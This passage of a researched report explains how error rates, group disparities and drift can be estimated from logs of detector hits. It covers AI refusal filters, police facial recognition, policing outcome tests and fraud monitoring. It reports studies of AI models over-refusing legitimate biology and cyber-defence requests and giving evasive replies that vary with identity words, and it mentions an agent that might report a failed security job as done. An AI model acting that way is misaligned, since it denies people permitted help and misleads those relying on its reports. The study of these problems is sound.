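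That figure shows how much a count of refusals can reveal, but whether the remaining refusals were correct depends on what the filter is meant to block. Anthropic's filter includes a safety margin, so it blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. Blocking a student's question in that margin is a false alert if only dangerous requests count as real cases, but a true hit if real cases also include requests close enough to dangerous ones that the company wants to block them.

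Biologists still got many refusals in September. LatchBio, which tests models on biology tasks, made 10,552 runs of Fable 5.1. On one benchmark the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks, so its accuracy there can't be compared with the accuracy of a model that answered all 100. Refusals also varied by organism. Fable 5.1 never refused tasks about zebrafish or mice, but it refused some analyses of human genomes that carried no clear risk.

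On tasks related to biological weapons, most refusals came almost at once, probably from a filter on the input. On other tasks, most came partway through the work, typically after the model had written about 1,900 tokens (word fragments), and 40% of these refusals involved opening a common type of biological data file. Anthropic explains in a help article on its Opus models that the filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A log with only the user's question might therefore not contain the text that caused the refusal.

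In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts from student teams who needed immediate help defending computer networks against professional attackers in a contest. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 291 (12.2%), counting unusably vague answers as refusals. The refusal rate was 30.5% for prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. For requests to make a system more secure, it was 43.8%.

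The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which the student claimed to be authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others. Removing the claim from the first group lowered its refusal rate to 13.7%. Judging by these percentages, only about 135 prompts included such a claim, so removing it led to roughly 11 fewer refusals. But *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found a similar effect from references to legal authority, which makes this result less likely to be chance.

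### Identity, dialect and language

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether refusals depend on who seems to be asking. They gave two small open models the beginnings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences on sensitive topics and asked for a one-sentence completion. Each request had six versions. In three, the user claimed to be a White, Black or Singaporean man. The other three gave no identity and phrased the instruction in standard American English, African American Vernacular English or Singaporean English.

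Of the two models, Qwen never refused and Gemma refused about 13% of the time. Stating "Black" instead of "White" raised Gemma's chance of refusal by 7.5 percentage points, but the difference nearly disappeared when the instruction was in African American Vernacular English.

Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were explicit. The rest were replies such as a request for the full prompt. Haq and Saldías attribute the gap to safety training that reacts to identity words. Some of these replies look more like confusion about an unfinished sentence, but confusion alone wouldn't explain why the word "Black" made them more common.

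A provider that logged completed answers would have recorded those 1,705 replies as answers and missed the pattern. A provider that counted only explicit refusals would have found a rate of 0.3% and might have drawn the wrong conclusion about who was affected. The user who claimed to be White received the most explicit refusals (15), but the user who claimed to be Black received the most evasive replies (630).

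The evidence is mixed on whether models refuse more often in English or in other languages. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, while Google's Gemini refused none in either. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 medical questions to four models in each of nine languages. The older GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2% (eight questions) in Zulu, while the newer GPT-5.4 refused about two of the 3,600 questions across all nine languages.

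Refusal rates often differ more between models than between users. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that when a prompt included a Black persona, some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models on pictures of people. Four refused at most 2.2% of questions about any group, but one refused 65% of questions about Asian people and 49% about Middle Eastern people. Some of that model's refusals were blank replies, which a log might easily record as completed.

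### A count and a reason code

A provider can learn its refusal rate without storing anyone's words. Each time the system gives no answer, it adds one to a counter for the reason: the model declined, a filter blocked the request, the input was unusable or the system was unsure. These counters and a count of all requests are enough to calculate the range of 85.5% to 95.5% in the example. Engineers can also use the separate counters to decide whether to retrain the model or the filter.

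When Anthropic's filter blocks a request, the response usually already includes a policy category such as "cyber". The model's own refusals have no such category, so the provider needs software to recognise them from their wording before the provider deletes the text. Haq and Saldías identified refusals with a list of phrases and checked the results by hand on 504 responses. The list flagged no proper answers as refusals and missed only two or three refusals, but they had built it from this kind of test, so it might do worse on ordinary conversations.

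The counters can't show whether a refusal was right. To find out, reviewers need to read a random sample of the refused requests, as they would for non-hits. If they read 50 of the 100 refusals in the example and found that the system should have answered 40, then about 80 of the 100 refusals were wrong. Accuracy over all requests would be 875 out of 1,000, or 87.5%, give or take about one point. The provider has to keep the text of those 50 requests until someone has read them. If even that is too sensitive, the provider can estimate wrongful refusals with harmless planted prompts, though these may not resemble real requests.

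### Users who give up

Even a complete log of refusals counts requests, not people. Someone who rephrases a question five times before getting an answer adds five refusals, while someone who gives up after the first adds one. A random number for each session, which the provider needn't link to a name, would distinguish these cases. Campbell and colleagues point out that an AI agent working alone may not rephrase at all. It could fail to secure a system and still report the job as done.

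When people stop using a system, its refusal rate can fall even though the system hasn't changed. Suppose 900 ordinary users and 100 biologists each send one request a month, and the system refuses 2% of the ordinary users' requests and 80% of the biologists'. The refusal rate is 9.8%. If 75 of the biologists give up, the rate drops to 4.1% the next month, and a manager who saw the drop would probably conclude that the filter had improved.

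The provider can check whether refusals drive users away by comparing how many users come back after a refusal with how many come back after an answer. The comparison is fairest between people who asked similar things, since biologists may differ from other users in how often they return. It still leaves out people who never tried the system because a colleague had told them it wouldn't help.

Keeping more data can also drive users away. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it store their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on the model because it would have had to hand over its private questions to Anthropic.

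## Differences in error between groups

An analyst can compare two detectors that watch the same crowd because the unknown number of wanted people is the same for both and cancels out. When the analyst compares two groups of people, each group has its own unknown number of wanted members, so the numbers don't cancel. A log of hits can therefore show the same alert rate for both groups when the software misses far more wanted people in one of them, or very different rates when it works equally well for both.

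### Equal hits, unequal misses

For any group, the number of true hits per person screened is the group's prevalence multiplied by the detector's sensitivity for that group. Call these *h*, *p* and *s*. Then for two groups,

*s*₁ / *s*₂ = (*h*₁ / *h*₂) × (*p*₂ / *p*₁).

If someone has checked the hits and counted the people screened in each group, the log gives *h*₁ and *h*₂ but not the prevalences.

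Suppose 100,000 people from each group walk past a camera.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 100 | 75 |
| True hits | 60 | 60 |
| Misses | 40 | 15 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% |

The log shows 0.6 true hits per 1,000 people in both groups, even though prevalence is 1.0 per 1,000 in Group 1 and 0.75 in Group 2. Sensitivity is therefore 60% in Group 1 and 80% in Group 2, which matches the ratio of 0.75 from the formula.

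A log of hits can also make the software look more accurate for one group when it isn't. If 100 listed people from Group 1 and 75 from Group 2 walked past, and the software recognised 80% of each, the log would have 80 true hits from Group 1 and 60 from Group 2. Someone could conclude that the software is better at recognising Group 1, but the whole gap comes from how many listed people in each group walked past.

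To compare the groups' sensitivities, the analyst needs only the ratio of their prevalences, which may be easier to estimate than the prevalences themselves. If two groups have equal hit rates and neither prevalence is more than a third higher than the other, the ratio of their sensitivities must be between 0.75 and 1.33. But to claim that the sensitivities are within 10% of each other, a police force would have to know the ratio of prevalences to within about 10%.

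### Eight false alerts out of ten

False alerts are easier to compare because prevalence hardly affects the false positive rate. The analyst still needs to know how many people from each group the system screened.

The BBC reported that the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition cameras wrongly flagged ten people between September 2024 and September 2025, eight of whom were Black. Officers did not stop four of the ten, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes. Big Brother Watch called the 80% figure disturbing. The force replied that the sample was very small, and its annual report described any demographic imbalances as "not statistically significant".

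The 80% is the Black share of the false alerts, which is different from a Black passer-by's risk of setting one off. If *b* is the Black share of the faces scanned, then Black people's false alert rate divided by everyone else's is

(8 / *b*) / (2 / (1 − *b*)) = 4 × (1 − *b*) / *b*.

| Black share of faces scanned | Ratio of false alert rates | 95% confidence interval | Chance of eight or more out of ten if the rates were equal |
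|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 26 | 5 to 250 | 4 in a million |
| 20% | 16 | 3 to 155 | 8 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.8 to 39 | 5% |
| 80% | 1 | 0.2 to 10 | 68% |

The Metropolitan Police log has no column for ethnicity, so nobody can tell from it which row applies. The first row uses the Black share of London's population in the 2021 census. The share in the crowds at the cameras may be different, since the force chooses where to put the cameras.

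Ten alerts are very few, so the intervals are wide. The imbalance would still be significant at the usual 5% level unless Black people made up at least 44% of the faces scanned, which would be surprising because their census share was below 30% in every London borough. The force may have been making a different comparison, perhaps with the ethnic mix of its watchlists. Strangers are most likely to resemble listed people of their own sex and ethnicity, so a list with many Black men on it will produce more false alerts for Black men in the crowd even if the software tells all faces apart equally well. That would explain the imbalance, but a Black commuter would still face a higher risk of a false alert.

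A smaller difference would be very hard to detect with so few alerts. If Black people were 20% of the crowd and their false alert rate were twice everyone else's, the force would need about 80 false alerts to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Collecting that many would take eight years at the current rate.

Laboratory tests can use lower thresholds to produce more errors. A 2023 test of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition software found significantly more false positives among Black participants at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The force now uses 0.64, where false alerts are rarer.

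The force could easily collect the missing figure, the Black share of the crowd. If an observer tallied 1,000 passing faces by apparent ethnicity, over periods typical of the year, the force would know that share to within about three percentage points without storing any pictures.

### What happens after an alert

After the Cambridge test found that the software recognised Black participants more often than others, Essex Police reviewed outcome data from its earlier deployments for signs of unequal treatment. The force reports that the review does not indicate a disparity "following an alert, intervention, or arrest" for any demographic group. It considers its threshold equitable and plans to keep checking this by reviewing positive alerts and their outcomes.

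That finding can be correct even if the software is much better at recognising one group. Suppose that 100 listed Black people and 400 other listed people walk past. The software recognises 60% of the first group and 48% of the second, roughly as in the Cambridge test, and officers arrest a third of those it flags.

| | Black people | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Listed people who walked past | 100 | 400 |
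| True hits | 60 | 192 |
| Arrests | 20 | 64 |
| Arrests per hit | 33% | 33% |
| Misses | 40 | 208 |
| Arrests per listed person who walked past | 20% | 16% |

The software missed 40% of the listed Black people who walked past and 52% of the other listed people, so the listed Black people were a quarter more likely to be arrested. A review that starts from the alerts doesn't find this disparity, because it finds 33% for both groups.

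Data from after an alert show whether officers treat flagged people alike. They also include every false alert that someone identified. The people the system missed were never stopped, so reviewers have no outcomes to compare for them.

A record of who is on the watchlist would supply some of the missing information. Suppose a list has 500 Black people and 1,500 others, and over a few months the system correctly flags 50 of the Black people and 100 of the others. That is 10% of the first group and 6.7% of the second, a ratio of 1.5. Either the software is 1.5 times as sensitive for Black people, or the Black people on the list are 1.5 times as likely to walk past the cameras, or both factors contribute. If a test with volunteers put the ratio of sensitivities at 1.25, as the Cambridge figures suggest, the Black people on the list would be 1.2 times as likely as the others to walk past the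 cameras.

Essex Police does not normally collect the ethnicity of people on its watchlist. It says this is because only crime data and intelligence decide who is listed, and personal characteristics play no part. Even if ethnicity plays no part in compiling the list, the force could still count it afterwards. According to Biometric Update, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, recommends that forces routinely test for bias, including bias from the make-up of watchlists.

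### Records of people the police selected

The same problem arises when officers, rather than cameras, choose whom to check. South Wales Police officers can photograph someone with a phone and search for the face in police databases. In 2025, 24% of the people they chose to scan were from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Ethnic minorities make up about 7% of the area's population and 11% of the people arrested there. They were about 4.2 times as likely as white people to be scanned relative to population, and about 2.6 times as likely relative to arrests.

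The second comparison accounts for differences in offending only if arrests reflect offending. If officers arrest some people too readily, the baseline contains the same bias, and dividing by the baseline hides part of the disparity.

Economists have long tried to detect bias using only data on the people police chose to search. The outcome test, which goes back to Gary Becker, compares how often searches of each group find something. If searches of one group succeed less often, officers are presumably searching that group on weaker evidence. Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, applied the test to drivers on a Maryland highway. Searches found contraband about a third of the time for both Black and white drivers, which they took as evidence against prejudice towards Black drivers.

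A known flaw of the test is that it compares the average results of searches, whereas bias shows in how little evidence officers need before they search. Suppose officers can judge how likely each driver is to be carrying drugs.

| | Local drivers | Visiting drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers with strong signs | 100, of whom 90% carry drugs | 100, of whom 75% carry drugs |
| Drivers with faint signs | 100, of whom 60% carry drugs | 100, of whom 60% carry drugs |
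| Success rate if officers search anyone above 50% | 75% | 67.5% |
| Success rate if officers search locals above 50% but visitors only above 70% | 75% | 75% |

If officers apply the same 50% standard to everyone, their searches of visitors succeed less often, and the test wrongly suggests bias against visitors. If they search locals who show faint signs but not equally suspicious visitors, the success rates are equal and the test detects no bias. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality.

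Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, used data on 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina to estimate how much evidence officers required before searching drivers from each group. They combined the success rate of searches with the share of stopped drivers whom officers searched, and found that officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on less evidence than white drivers. Their method needs records of drivers who were stopped but not searched, and an assumption about how suspicion varies within each group.

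A police force that compared its software's precision across ethnic groups would be running the outcome test. Precision could be 99% for two groups even if the software recognised 90% of the wanted people in one group and 50% in the other.

In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020), Knox, Lowe and Mummolo examined studies of police violence that rely on records of stops. If officers stop people partly because of their race, the people of different races in those records are not comparable.

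| | White people | Minority people |
|---|---|---|
| People officers encountered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops on strong grounds | 100 | 100 |
| Use of force in those stops | 20 | 30 |
| Stops on weak grounds | 0 | 100 |
| Use of force in those stops | 0 | 2 |
| Force per recorded stop | 20% | 16% |
| Force per encounter | 2.0% | 3.2% |

Among people stopped on strong grounds, officers use force more often on minority people. In the records, officers appear gentler with minority people overall because the 100 extra stops, which rarely lead to force, bring the average down. Knox and colleagues derived limits on the true effect of race. The limits depend on how many of the recorded minority stops would not have happened to a white person, which is not in the records. They reanalysed stops in New York and found that the usual method can severely underestimate bias or hide it completely.

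Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2022) replied, in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, that such records can still answer a narrower question. An analyst can test whether prosecutors charge arrested people of different races alike by comparing people with similar files, even if some of the arrests were biased. This works only if the files contain everything relevant that differs between the groups. Knox and colleagues' argument gives a reason to doubt that they do, because officers who arrest one group on weaker grounds may not write those grounds down. The Essex review of outcomes after an alert also addresses this narrower kind of question.

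*A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing* (Zhao, Keele and colleagues, 2022) proposed measuring the ratio of risks among everyone officers encounter. In the example, minority people are 0.8 times as likely to face force once stopped but twice as likely to be stopped, so the ratio is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which matches 3.2% to 2.0%. The calculation needs the racial mix of all encounters, which must come from outside the stop records. In the paper's reanalysis of the New York data, ignoring the selection again made the disparity look much smaller than it probably was.

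### Fairness corrections and bounds

Developers sometimes adjust a system until its error rates are equal across groups. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) showed that this adjustment can fail if an earlier, biased process selected the data.

The two groups at the start of this section have 60 true hits each. A supplier could tune a new version of the software to recognise 54 of the 60 past hits in each group, which would give it a sensitivity of 90% for both on the records. If it also recognised a quarter of the people the old version missed (10 of the 40 in Group 1 and about 4 of the 15 in Group 2), its real sensitivity would be 64% for Group 1 and 77% for Group 2. Group 1 would still have more misses than Group 2, as it did under the old software, but the supplier would report equal sensitivity for both.

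Using New York's stop-and-frisk records, Kallus and Zhou found that when error rates were equalised between groups of people whom police had stopped, they remained unequal in the wider population. Kallus and Zhou could estimate and reduce the remaining gap by reweighting the records, but this required separate data on that population.

Without data on each group's misses, an analyst can only put bounds on the difference between groups. A log with a total count for each group is consistent with almost any miss rate for a rare target, so the difference could be nearly 100 percentage points in either direction. Assumptions narrow this range less for a comparison than for a single group. If the software made 60 true hits in each of two groups and missed between 10 and 40 listed people in each, its sensitivity is between 60% and 86% for each group. That may be precise enough for some purposes,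 but the two sensitivities could still differ by up to 26 points in either direction.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops a general version of this approach. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. The method lets the analyst state how far rejected applicants might differ from accepted ones with the same recorded details, then calculates the range of results possible under that assumption. With data from an Australian financial institution, changing the assumption substantially changed how credit scores compared across groups.

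Random assignment sometimes makes it possible to estimate the missing outcomes. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) studied bail decisions in New York City, where courts learn whether defendants misbehave before trial only if a judge releases them. Judges get cases more or less at random, and some release nearly everyone. By extrapolating from the most lenient judges, the paper estimated how common misconduct would be in each racial group if the courts released everybody. It then estimated an algorithm's errors by race and found that the algorithm discriminated against Black defendants even though its training data did not include race.

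An operator could lower the threshold for a random tenth of its traffic and compare how many real cases from each group score just below the normal threshold.

### Searches of the police image database

British police also use face recognition after a crime to compare a face from CCTV or a phone with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. A trained operator looks at the photos the software returns, and an investigating officer reviews any match before acting on it.

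In this use, a test found a bias that case records had not revealed. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photos of the same 401 participants whose walks the laboratory replayed for Essex. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches in which the participant's own custody-style photo was among about 180,000 in the database, and 3,914 in which it was not, so the right answer to every search was known. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513.

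With a threshold, a search can return nobody, which is the correct result if the person isn't in the database.

| Threshold | Sensitivity, all participants | False positive rate, White | False positive rate, Asian | False positive rate, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
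| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.80, the gap in false positive rates between Black and White participants shrank from 39 percentage points to about 5, but the ratio between the rates grew from about 4 to more than 100. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software recognised 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black participants, so the groups now differed in how often the software missed them.

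A false match in such a search harms the person whose custody photo the software returns, who is usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the unknown person in the picture. The mix of people police search for therefore matters as well as the software, and in some of the laboratory's examples it mattered more. The laboratory calculated who would appear as the top wrong candidate at a threshold of 0.70 if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. Black women account for about 1% of those arrests but would be 9% of the wrong candidates, while white men account for 69% of the arrests and would be 29% of the wrong candidates.

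The Home Office acknowledged that the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It also reported that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. In the laboratory's results, sensitivity that high occurs at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to disclose the threshold police use.

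Police chiefs learned of the test's findings in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that the share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Both percentages include correct and incorrect matches. To judge what they lost with the higher threshold, the forces would have needed to know how many of the missing matches were the right person.

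Case records did not reveal the bias. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, Wilding and Boffey found, and nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a wrong match. Someone questioned but not arrested may never learn that a face search was the reason. The regulator, the ICO, did not learn of the bias from the records either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it said it was disappointed to have learned of the bias only the week before. Ministers had known since October 2024, according to a government statement on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page.

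The Home Office bought a new algorithm that can run at settings with no significant variation between groups, and planned to test it in early 2026. The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine whether the bias had affected people. The inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and in a few cases officers had relied on a match too heavily and taken inappropriate action.

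Police ran 291,341 searches of this kind in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). If reviewers took a random sample of these hits and established who was in each picture, they could estimate how many matches were wrong and which groups the wrong matches affected. But CaraComp also reports that police do not always log their searches, and a sample can include only logged searches.

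## Changes over time

Comparing a detector's hits with its hits from a few months earlier raises the same problem as comparing two groups of people, because each period has its own unknown number of real cases. If hits fall, the detector may be missing more wanted people, or fewer wanted people may be walking past it.

Researchers use the term "drift" for changes that happen after a system goes into use. The inputs can change, as when winter light makes images of faces darker. The prevalence of what the system is looking for can change, as when fewer wanted people visit a high street. The system's accuracy can also change, perhaps because of a software update or because fraudsters have found a new trick. One change often causes another. For example, faces are usually harder to recognise in darker images, so a change in lighting can also reduce accuracy.

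### Seventy hits instead of a hundred

The share of cases on which a system fires is

hit rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate.

The first part is true hits and the second is false alerts. Suppose false alerts are negligible and a system's hits fall from 100 per 100,000 faces in one month to 70 in the next.

| | Listed people per 100,000 faces | Sensitivity | Hits | Misses |
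|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 125 | 80% | 100 | 25 |
| Second month, if prevalence fell by 30% | 87.5 | 80% | 70 | 17.5 |
| Second month, if sensitivity fell | 125 | 56% | 70 | 55 |
| Second month, if prevalence rose and sensitivity halved | 175 | 40% | 70 | 105 |

The log has 70 hits in all three versions of the second month, but the number of misses could have fallen by almost a third or more than quadrupled. A steady number of hits doesn't rule out a drop in sensitivity either, because the system would still make 100 hits if prevalence rose by half and sensitivity fell by a third.

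### Thirty deployments in Croydon

The Metropolitan Police log for 2026 has 30 deployments at North End, a shopping street in Croydon, all with the threshold at 0.64.

| Deployment | Duration | Alerts | Faces seen | Alerts per 1,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January | 4h 14m | 17 | 21,270 | 0.80 |
| 11 February | 4h 55m | 11 | 32,962 | 0.33 |
| 16 April | 2h 27m | 18 | 12,510 | 1.44 |
| All 30, January to October | | 421 | 620,911 | 0.68 |

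Every alert on the three dates was correct, so false alerts did not contribute to the changes. The rate more than quadrupled between February and April.

The crowd may have included more wanted people in April, or fewer other shoppers. The watchlist was also different, because the force compiles a new one for each deployment, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The list had 17,249 names in February and 17,808 in April, and the log doesn't show how many names appeared on both.

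The system may also have worked better in April. Sensitivity varies with the day and place, although the range of 84% to 93% in the 2022 footage would explain only a small part of a fourfold rise. The equipment could have changed too. From October 2025 to March 2026 the force tested cameras mounted on lampposts at each end of the high street instead of on vans, and it planned to keep using them. The log does not record the type of camera or the software version.

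The number of faces could also matter, because people in a thicker crowd are more likely to hide one another from the camera. About 6,700 faces an hour went past in February and 5,100 in April.

The differences between the three rows are more likely to be due to chance than they look, because February's rate was the lowest of the 30 and April's was the highest. If the true rate had been 0.68 all year, the 30 rates would vary at least this much by chance about one time in three. Real differences of about a fifth from one day to the next are still possible, since a typical deployment produced only 14 alerts.

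To have an 80% chance of noticing a lasting 30% fall in the rate, the force would need about 11 deployments before the fall and 11 after it. At the 2026 pace, that would take three or four months on each side. Even if the force detected the fall, it would not know the cause.

### What the hits can show

A fall in precision is weak evidence of more misses, because precision also falls when fewer wanted people walk past and the number of false alerts stays the same.

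If false alerts rise while the crowd stays the same size, something about the system, the watchlist or the passers-by has changed. But the system may also be missing fewer wanted people. For example, a software update that raised everyone's score by 0.03 would push both more strangers and more wanted people over the threshold.

A new kind of false alert shows that the inputs have changed. If a spam filter starts blocking an airline's boarding passes, the airline has probably changed its emails in a way the filter's training didn't cover. Spammers may have changed theirs too. The false alerts don't show whether the filter is missing more spam, so it makes sense to check some of the messages that got through.

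The scores of true hits are better evidence. If prevalence falls because fewer wanted people of every kind walk past, the remaining hits should have the same distribution of scores as before. If faces become harder to recognise, a larger share of the scores falls close to the threshold. Suppose the scores again follow the narrow bell curve, with an average of 0.75 and a spread of 0.10, and a change in the light lowers every score by 0.05.

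| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate at a threshold of 0.64 | 14% | 27% |
| Average score of true hits | 0.775 | 0.746 |
| Share of true hits scoring below 0.68 | 12% | 20% |

With 100 hits before the change and 84 after it, chance would produce a gap this large between the two averages only about one time in a hundred. The comparison works only within one version of the software, because an update can change the scale of the scores. It also can't detect a failure that pushes people's scores far below the threshold, as bad watchlist photos do. If a third of wanted people started wearing masks, the number of hits would fall by a third, but the average score of the remaining hits would stay at 0.775.

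### Detecting drift without the truth

Many drift detectors track a model's error rate and raise an alarm when it worsens. They need the correct answer for each case soon after the model decides, but that answer often arrives late or never. Other methods use only the inputs or the model's own outputs.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real data sets in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*. They shuffled each data set to remove any existing drift, introduced a change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each kind of change. The table gives the average rank after a sudden change, where 1 is best, for SEED, which tracks errors, and ABCD(X), which tracks only inputs.

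| Change | SEED | ABCD(X) |
|---|---|---|
| The columns of the input data swap places | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| One class of case becomes rarer | 3.9 | 13.1 |
| The correct answer for one class changes | 1.1 | 13.1 |

The second row is a change in prevalence and the third a change in accuracy, so the detector that used only inputs was close to the worst at detecting either. SEED had an advantage because it received the correct answer after every case. With a hits-only log, the only errors it could track would be false alerts.

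Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, ran a similar experiment on about 590,000 payment transactions, with labels showing which ones were fraudulent arriving 30 to 180 days late. Monitoring without labels detected every change that affected the inputs, but none of the changes in which the inputs looked the same and a different set of transactions was fraudulent. No method without labels could detect those changes, and fraudsters who imitate ordinary customers try to cause this kind of change.

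A label-free alarm can also be a nuisance if the change it detects is harmless. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method meant to flag only changes that hurt accuracy. D3M draws many slightly different versions of a model, all of which fit the training data. On new inputs, it finds the version whose predictions differ most often from the main model's, and raises an alarm if they differ unusually often. With samples of 50 inputs, it detected 99% of real declines on tissue slides from a new hospital, but 69% on heart disease records, where the results varied widely between runs. It rarely raised an alarm on hospital records that changed over several years without much loss of accuracy.

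Some methods also estimate the number of misses. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022), a test on objects in the sky, gives the formula for one of them. The method needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 10% of the cases given a 10% chance are real. The estimated number of misses is the sum of the probabilities of all the cases below the threshold. If a filter blocks 40 of 1,000 messages, and their probabilities add up to 36, it has probably made 36 true hits. If the other 960 messages have an average probability of 1%, about 9.6 of them are misses, and the sensitivity is 36 out of 45.6, or 79%. A log that records only hits can supply the 36 but not the 9.6, because it leaves out the 960 messages that weren't blocked.

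Calibration tends to fail when conditions change, which is when an operator most needs the estimate. A face that scores 0.60 is more likely to belong to a wanted person when more wanted people are about, so a change in prevalence alone can make the probabilities wrong. Solozobov warns that these estimates usually become too optimistic when the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes MOVAL, a tool that is less sensitive to changes in prevalence because it calibrates each class of case separately. Another approach reweights old cases with known answers until they resemble the current inputs. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), this normally assumes that the relationship between inputs and correct answers hasn't changed.

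All these methods need data on the non-hits, whether inputs or scores. A force that won't keep faces could keep a daily count of how many non-hits scored in each band, such as 0.60 to 0.62. These counts would contain no personal data and would show whether scores below the threshold were drifting.

A drift alarm still needs checking. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) point out in *The Window Dilemma* that a detector compares two stretches of data, so its result depends on where the analyst divides them. Operators can rarely confirm that a detected change was real. In the paper's tests, ordinary models without drift detection often did better than models that adapted when a detector raised an alarm.

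### Reports that arrive late

Misses often come to light through complaints, which take time, while hits enter the log at once. A detector can therefore seem to have improved recently when it hasn't.

Suppose a bank blocks 80 fraudulent payments every month and misses 20. Customers report 50% of the missed payments in the same month, 30% in the next month and 20% in the month after that. At the end of June, the bank reviews the last three months.

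| Month | Blocked | Misses reported so far | Apparent sensitivity | Corrected misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20 |
| May | 80 | 16 | 83% | 16 / 0.8 = 20 |
| June | 80 | 10 | 89% | 10 / 0.5 = 20 |

Statisticians call this right truncation, because the data leave out every failure whose report will arrive after the date of the analysis. The correction, known as nowcasting, divides each month's count by the share of reports that should have arrived by now. The corrected figure is least certain for the latest month. If the June count had been 7 or 13 by chance, the corrected figure would have been 14 or 26.

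The bank has to learn the delay pattern from months old enough to be complete. Every June report it has seen arrived in June, so June's data alone would suggest that customers always report in the same month. The correction also fails if the delays change. If a new button in the bank's app led 80% of customers to report in the same month, the bank would have 16 reports for June and would wrongly conclude it had missed 32 payments.

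Some incidents are reported late to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that reports of self-driving car incidents came an average of 170 days after the event. A few very late reports account for much of that average. The curve fitted to the delays has a median of about 17 days, and it implies that 59% of the reports that will eventually come arrive within a month and 82% within six months. For deepfakes, the median delay since 2021 has been one day, so late reports have little effect on the trend.

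The larger problem is that a change in attention can look like a change in the number of incidents. The number of entries is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that someone reports and submits, much as true hits are prevalence multiplied by sensitivity. If entries double, there may be twice as many incidents, or journalists may be covering twice as large a share. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media, and that almost all the submitted incidents come from English-language reports.

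California's records of self-driving car collisions provide a check on the database's trends, because the state requires companies to report every collision during testing. From 2019 to early 2025, the database had at most four incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, and the two series were only weakly correlated (0.12). Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reports made little difference. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions then fell to almost none, but incidents in the database rose because of press coverage.

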